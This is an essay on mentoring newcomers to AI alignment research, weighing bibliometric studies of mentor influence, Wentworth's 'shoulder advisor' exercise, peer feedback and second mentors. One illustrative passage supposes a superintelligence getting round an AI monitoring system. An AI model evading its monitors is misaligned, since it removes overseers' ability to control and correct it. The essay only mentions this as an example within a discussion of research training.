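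A mentor can instead ask students for their own ideas and criticise those. This is slower at first, since most of the ideas will fail, but the students practise choosing what to work on. Good criticism can also save them months. Nanda thinks it can be extremely valuable to have a mentor who presses you to drop a direction that isn't working. But students may learn only to avoid ideas the mentor dislikes, as Wentworth's trainees may have done, and the mentor can't easily tell when this is happening.

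A mentor who holds back avoids this, but the student may then spend a year on an idea whose flaw the mentor could have explained in ten minutes. Holding back doesn't guarantee original thinking either. Benson-Tilsen complains about people who ask "alignment to what?" because that assumption is the easiest to question, and so avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

### Do successful scientists leave their mentor's topics?

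Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to learn whether good mentors help their students or merely attract good ones. Randomly assigning students to mentors could have answered this, but might have harmed the students' careers. Instead, they matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but had similar records before the prize, including citations, publications and number of students.

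The two groups of students got their first jobs at equally good universities. For about ten years, the students of mentors who never won a prize averaged more citations, 37 a year compared with 28, but then the students of future prizewinners overtook them. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimate that those students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves.

Protégés were also more likely to win prizes if their topics differed more from their mentor's, and if they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The strength of the second association is unclear because the article reports it inconsistently. In the text, the log odds of winning a prize fall by 1.5 as the share of joint papers goes from none to all, but the regression table implies a fall of about 2.8. Compared with someone who wrote 10% of their papers with their mentor, someone who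 wrote 30% had 43% lower odds of winning by the table's figure, and 26% lower by the text's.

Independence may partly result from success. Suppose two protégés each write ten papers with their mentor, but one writes 20 papers in total and the other writes 200. The share of joint papers is 50% for the first and 5% for the second, although both worked equally closely with the mentor at the start. The main model doesn't adjust for how many papers a protégé wrote. A long career also leaves more time to move to new topics.

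Later studies have conflicting results on whether distance from the mentor is good. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, analysed about 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They linked two papers if a later paper cited both, and measured how many links separated a mentee's papers from the mentor's. Mentees at a moderate distance had more citations than those who were very close or very far. A second measure of distance, based on the wording of titles and abstracts, gave the same pattern.

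Mentees who overtook their mentors had often begun with the mentor's secondary topics, on which the mentor had published less. In chemistry, 37% of all mentees had more impact than their mentor in secondary topics only, and 1% in primary topics only. This is partly because it is easier to overtake someone where they have done less work. But it suggests that a mentor could offer a newcomer a problem at the edge of the mentor's own agenda.

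Xing and colleagues could draw this curve only for people with careers of at least 30 years. They say they can't count those who tried to become independent early and then left academia. If many did, becoming independent early is riskier than it appears from the curve.

Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who had trained in American laboratories and then started their own. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's got more grants, publications and citations in their first ten years. Overlap was unrelated to how disruptive their early work was, so staying close to their adviser's research didn't seem to make their work less original, at least by that measure.

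Ding and colleagues found that overlap helped students less when the adviser had higher status, which counts against the idea that overlap helps because students share in their adviser's fame. They think advisers mainly pass on tacit knowledge, or skills that are hard to write down. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for their prizewinners, with choosing problems and framing questions as examples.

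These results may be compatible, since working closely with a mentor could help someone learn the craft and win early grants, while prizes go to people who later pursue their own ideas. But the studies differ in their fields, their measures and the people they leave out. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, found mixed results even early in careers. Students in France whose research was more independent of their supervisor's were more likely to start an academic career, and then published more articles but received fewer citations.

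### Do good mentors make good students?

In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) tested the effect of selection more directly, using about 8,000 economics PhDs from eight elite American universities. Graduates with at least one adviser in the top tenth for research output published about 0.7 more papers in leading journals over six years than other graduates. Graduates whose research was closer to their advisers' also did better, but writing papers with an adviser made no difference.

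An invented example shows why this could be misleading. A department has one famous adviser and one ordinary one, each with two students. The famous adviser's students would each publish four papers and the ordinary adviser's would each publish two, whoever advised them. Comparing the students suggests that the famous adviser adds two papers per student. But if the department replaced the ordinary adviser with a second famous one, its four students would still average three papers.

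Angrist and Diederichs therefore asked whether a university's graduates did better on average when the university employed more successful advisers. This comparison gave much weaker evidence that advisers matter, which suggests much of the apparent benefit comes from strong students choosing strong advisers. The evidence for a real effect was strongest for advisers' own research output.

Computer science is closer to alignment, but the data there don't fully support the advice to break away. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with Their Doctoral Advisors?* answers yes, "the sooner, the better", because graduates who immediately stopped publishing with their adviser had higher citation scores five and ten years later. But these graduates had already been more independent as students, writing 49% of their PhD papers with their adviser, compared with 69% for those who kept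 collaborating heavily. Those who stopped may have done so because they had plenty of ideas of their own.

None of these studies measured steering itself. A student can freely choose the mentor's topic, and even a mentor who assigns the topic can pick one far from their own. *Early career training and development of academic independence* comes closer, finding that Japanese life scientists who had more autonomy as trainees in the "upstream" parts of research, presumably including the choice of question, later tended to reach more independent and senior positions. But supervisors probably give more autonomy to students they already trust, so this result has the same selection problem.

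Changing topics is also a much smaller step than developing a new framework. A chemist who moves from one kind of molecule to another usually keeps the same idea of what counts as a good explanation. Similarly, an alignment student could choose a different problem from their mentor's, never coauthor anything with them, and still share all their assumptions about what would make AI safe.

### Learning to predict a mentor's objections

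Wentworth wanted his trainees to have a critic without depending on one. They spent three days responding to proposals as he or Yudkowsky would, to build what he calls a "shoulder advisor", an imagined person whose reactions they could consult later. He described it this way so that they would keep his views separate from their own. The rest of the time he said little about the content of their ideas, because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him.

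Wentworth thinks this worked fairly well. Several times he disagreed with something a participant had said, and the participant replied that they had predicted his objection from their model of him. They had kept their own opinion anyway. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that participants kept their own way of thinking.

Kulveit thought that keeping the imagined adviser at a distance might be the most important part of the exercise. His impression was that alignment research had probably suffered, on average, because too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts.

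An imagined adviser can limit which questions a trainee considers, even when the trainee disagrees with him. Suppose a trainee proposes a system for monitoring AI models, and the imagined Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence would get round it. The trainee may decide the objection is wrong, but they are now thinking about whether a superintelligence could defeat the monitor, and may never ask whether a company in a hurry would switch it off.

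Kulveit gave no examples of the harm, so it is hard to know how common it is. But imitations do spread. Nicholas Kross reported that someone at a conference had done "shoulder John" with them, imitating Wentworth's criticism, and that this had helped turn them away from bad ideas. Wentworth wasn't there to correct any mistakes in the imitation. He doesn't recommend the exercise to most groups, because it takes a lot of effort.

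Radford Neal worried that newcomers would accept a mentor's mistaken objections. He imagined a newcomer who proposes one idea after another while a mentor explains why each won't work, until the newcomer finds one that nobody has considered. One of the earlier ideas may have been good, but a newcomer used to such dismissals is unlikely to notice that the mentor's reason for rejecting it was wrong. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation.

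Wentworth replied that he doesn't teach like this and wants people to look for the holes in their own plans. His reply answers most of the objection, but it doesn't cover the days when he did give intensive feedback. Imagining a mentor's reaction could even make the problem worse, because it is easier to remember that Wentworth would reject an idea than exactly why.

Quintin Pope thought the field was too quick to dismiss ideas, often for bad reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making you smile. He thought this was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had clearly explained how it would fail. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove such things in a pre-paradigmatic field. He thought that if an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on, and one or two can keep working on it.

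This is sensible advice for someone choosing their own project. It is riskier for a mentor, who may make the same choice for many people. Suppose a mentor has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, and newcomers always obey. If everyone who has the idea goes to this mentor, there is a 30% chance that they all drop it. If they are divided among three such mentors who judge independently, the chance falls to about 3%. But if all three learned to judge ideas by imitating the same person, the chance could be close to 30% again.

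### Firm advice about how to think

Benson-Tilsen suggests that mentors of very motivated people try giving advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. He compares this to coaching a climber. The coach might suggest trying a greater variety of moves instead of telling the climber where to put a foot. The climber gets some help but still has to find the solution, and may find one that the coach hadn't thought of.

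He also wants advice to hold up when sent through an imaginary telephone to the past, which transmits the reasoning behind the advice instead of the words. Telling a student to trust a particular expert on a key question would arrive as advice to trust some expert on that question, which he thinks is probably wrong.

Abstract advice protects a student's independence better than a list of objections, but it is probably slower. A climber finds out at once whether a move works, but someone who tries more varied alignment proposals may not be able to tell which failed, and then needs specific criticism. Benson-Tilsen also limits the method to active students, who presumably need little help getting started.

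Nanda recommends a simpler exercise, in which students regularly paraphrase what their mentor has said and ask for corrections. Like Wentworth's exercise, this lets a student understand a view without accepting it. But here the mentor can correct the student's version, which should make it less crude.

### Peers and second mentors

Wentworth prefers that people practise finding flaws with peers rather than with a mentor, because they hesitate to question a mentor's judgement. He still wants them to read work by more experienced researchers and occasionally get feedback from one. AFFINE likewise had its participants learn mostly from each other.

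Peers are much easier to find than mentors, but a group of beginners can replace a mentor's authority more easily than a mentor's experience. If newcomers mostly arrive with the same few ideas, as Wentworth believes, they may overlook the same flaws. They also can't pass on tacit knowledge that none of them has.

The mentor doesn't have to be very senior. *What makes a productive research student?* (Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2022) found that, among 77,143 French PhD students, those with productive, mid-career supervisors who had little supervising experience tended to be more productive themselves. Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have poor judgement about which problems matter, so a mentor's own work is probably a better guide to their judgement than their rank is.

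A second mentor may help most if they disagree with the first. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 life scientists who had one mentor for their PhD and another afterwards. Those whose two mentors worked on dissimilar things, and whose own work resembled that of both, were more likely to go on to train others. The study compared only papers published before the end of training, so later success can't have produced the pattern. But the scientists had their mentors one after the other, and those able to combine two specialities may have been unusually good to begin with.

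Wentworth makes a similar guess about alignment. He expects people to mature more slowly if they concentrate on the details of one approach, and faster if they argue with people who see the problem very differently.

### When the mentor should speak

Mentors should probably share their views from the start when a newcomer is learning a technique or doing a first project, since rediscovering how to run an experiment has little benefit. When the newcomer is deciding what the alignment problem is, it makes sense for the mentor to wait until the newcomer has written down an answer. No study has tested the timing of a mentor's feedback on research ideas. The closest evidence comes from the German lessons on variance and the essay experiment with AI, and both support letting people try first if they have time.

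A mentor who holds back their view at first should do so only briefly and say when they will share it. AFFINE's participants tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted, and a mentor who stays silent for ten weeks encourages the same guessing. A mentor could say on Monday that they will give their view on Friday.

The programme also has to decide who criticises an idea first. The student could start by writing down the most likely way for it to fail. Two or three peers could criticise it next, and the mentor last, so that the mentor can concentrate on the flaws the others missed. If the mentor rejects the idea, a short written reason would meet part of Neal's objection, because the student could check that reason for mistakes.

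Wentworth suggests judging progress by how often people switch projects, since a switch often means they have changed their minds about the problem. He warns that the measure would fail if people tried to score well on it. It would also rise if students dropped whatever their mentor disliked, so a programme that uses it should ask them to explain each switch without mentioning who recommended it.

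Finally, the programme has to decide whether each student gets more than one mentor. Two full-time mentors would be expensive, and a beginner who hears opposite advice every week may get stuck. A cheaper option is to have one main mentor supervise the work and someone who works in a different framework spend an hour on the student's problem statement early in the programme and another near the end. That second person could come from another field. A senior researcher from outside alignment has suggested inviting experts from other disciplines to small workshops, partly because they ask alignment researchers to explain things that everyone in the field takes for granted.
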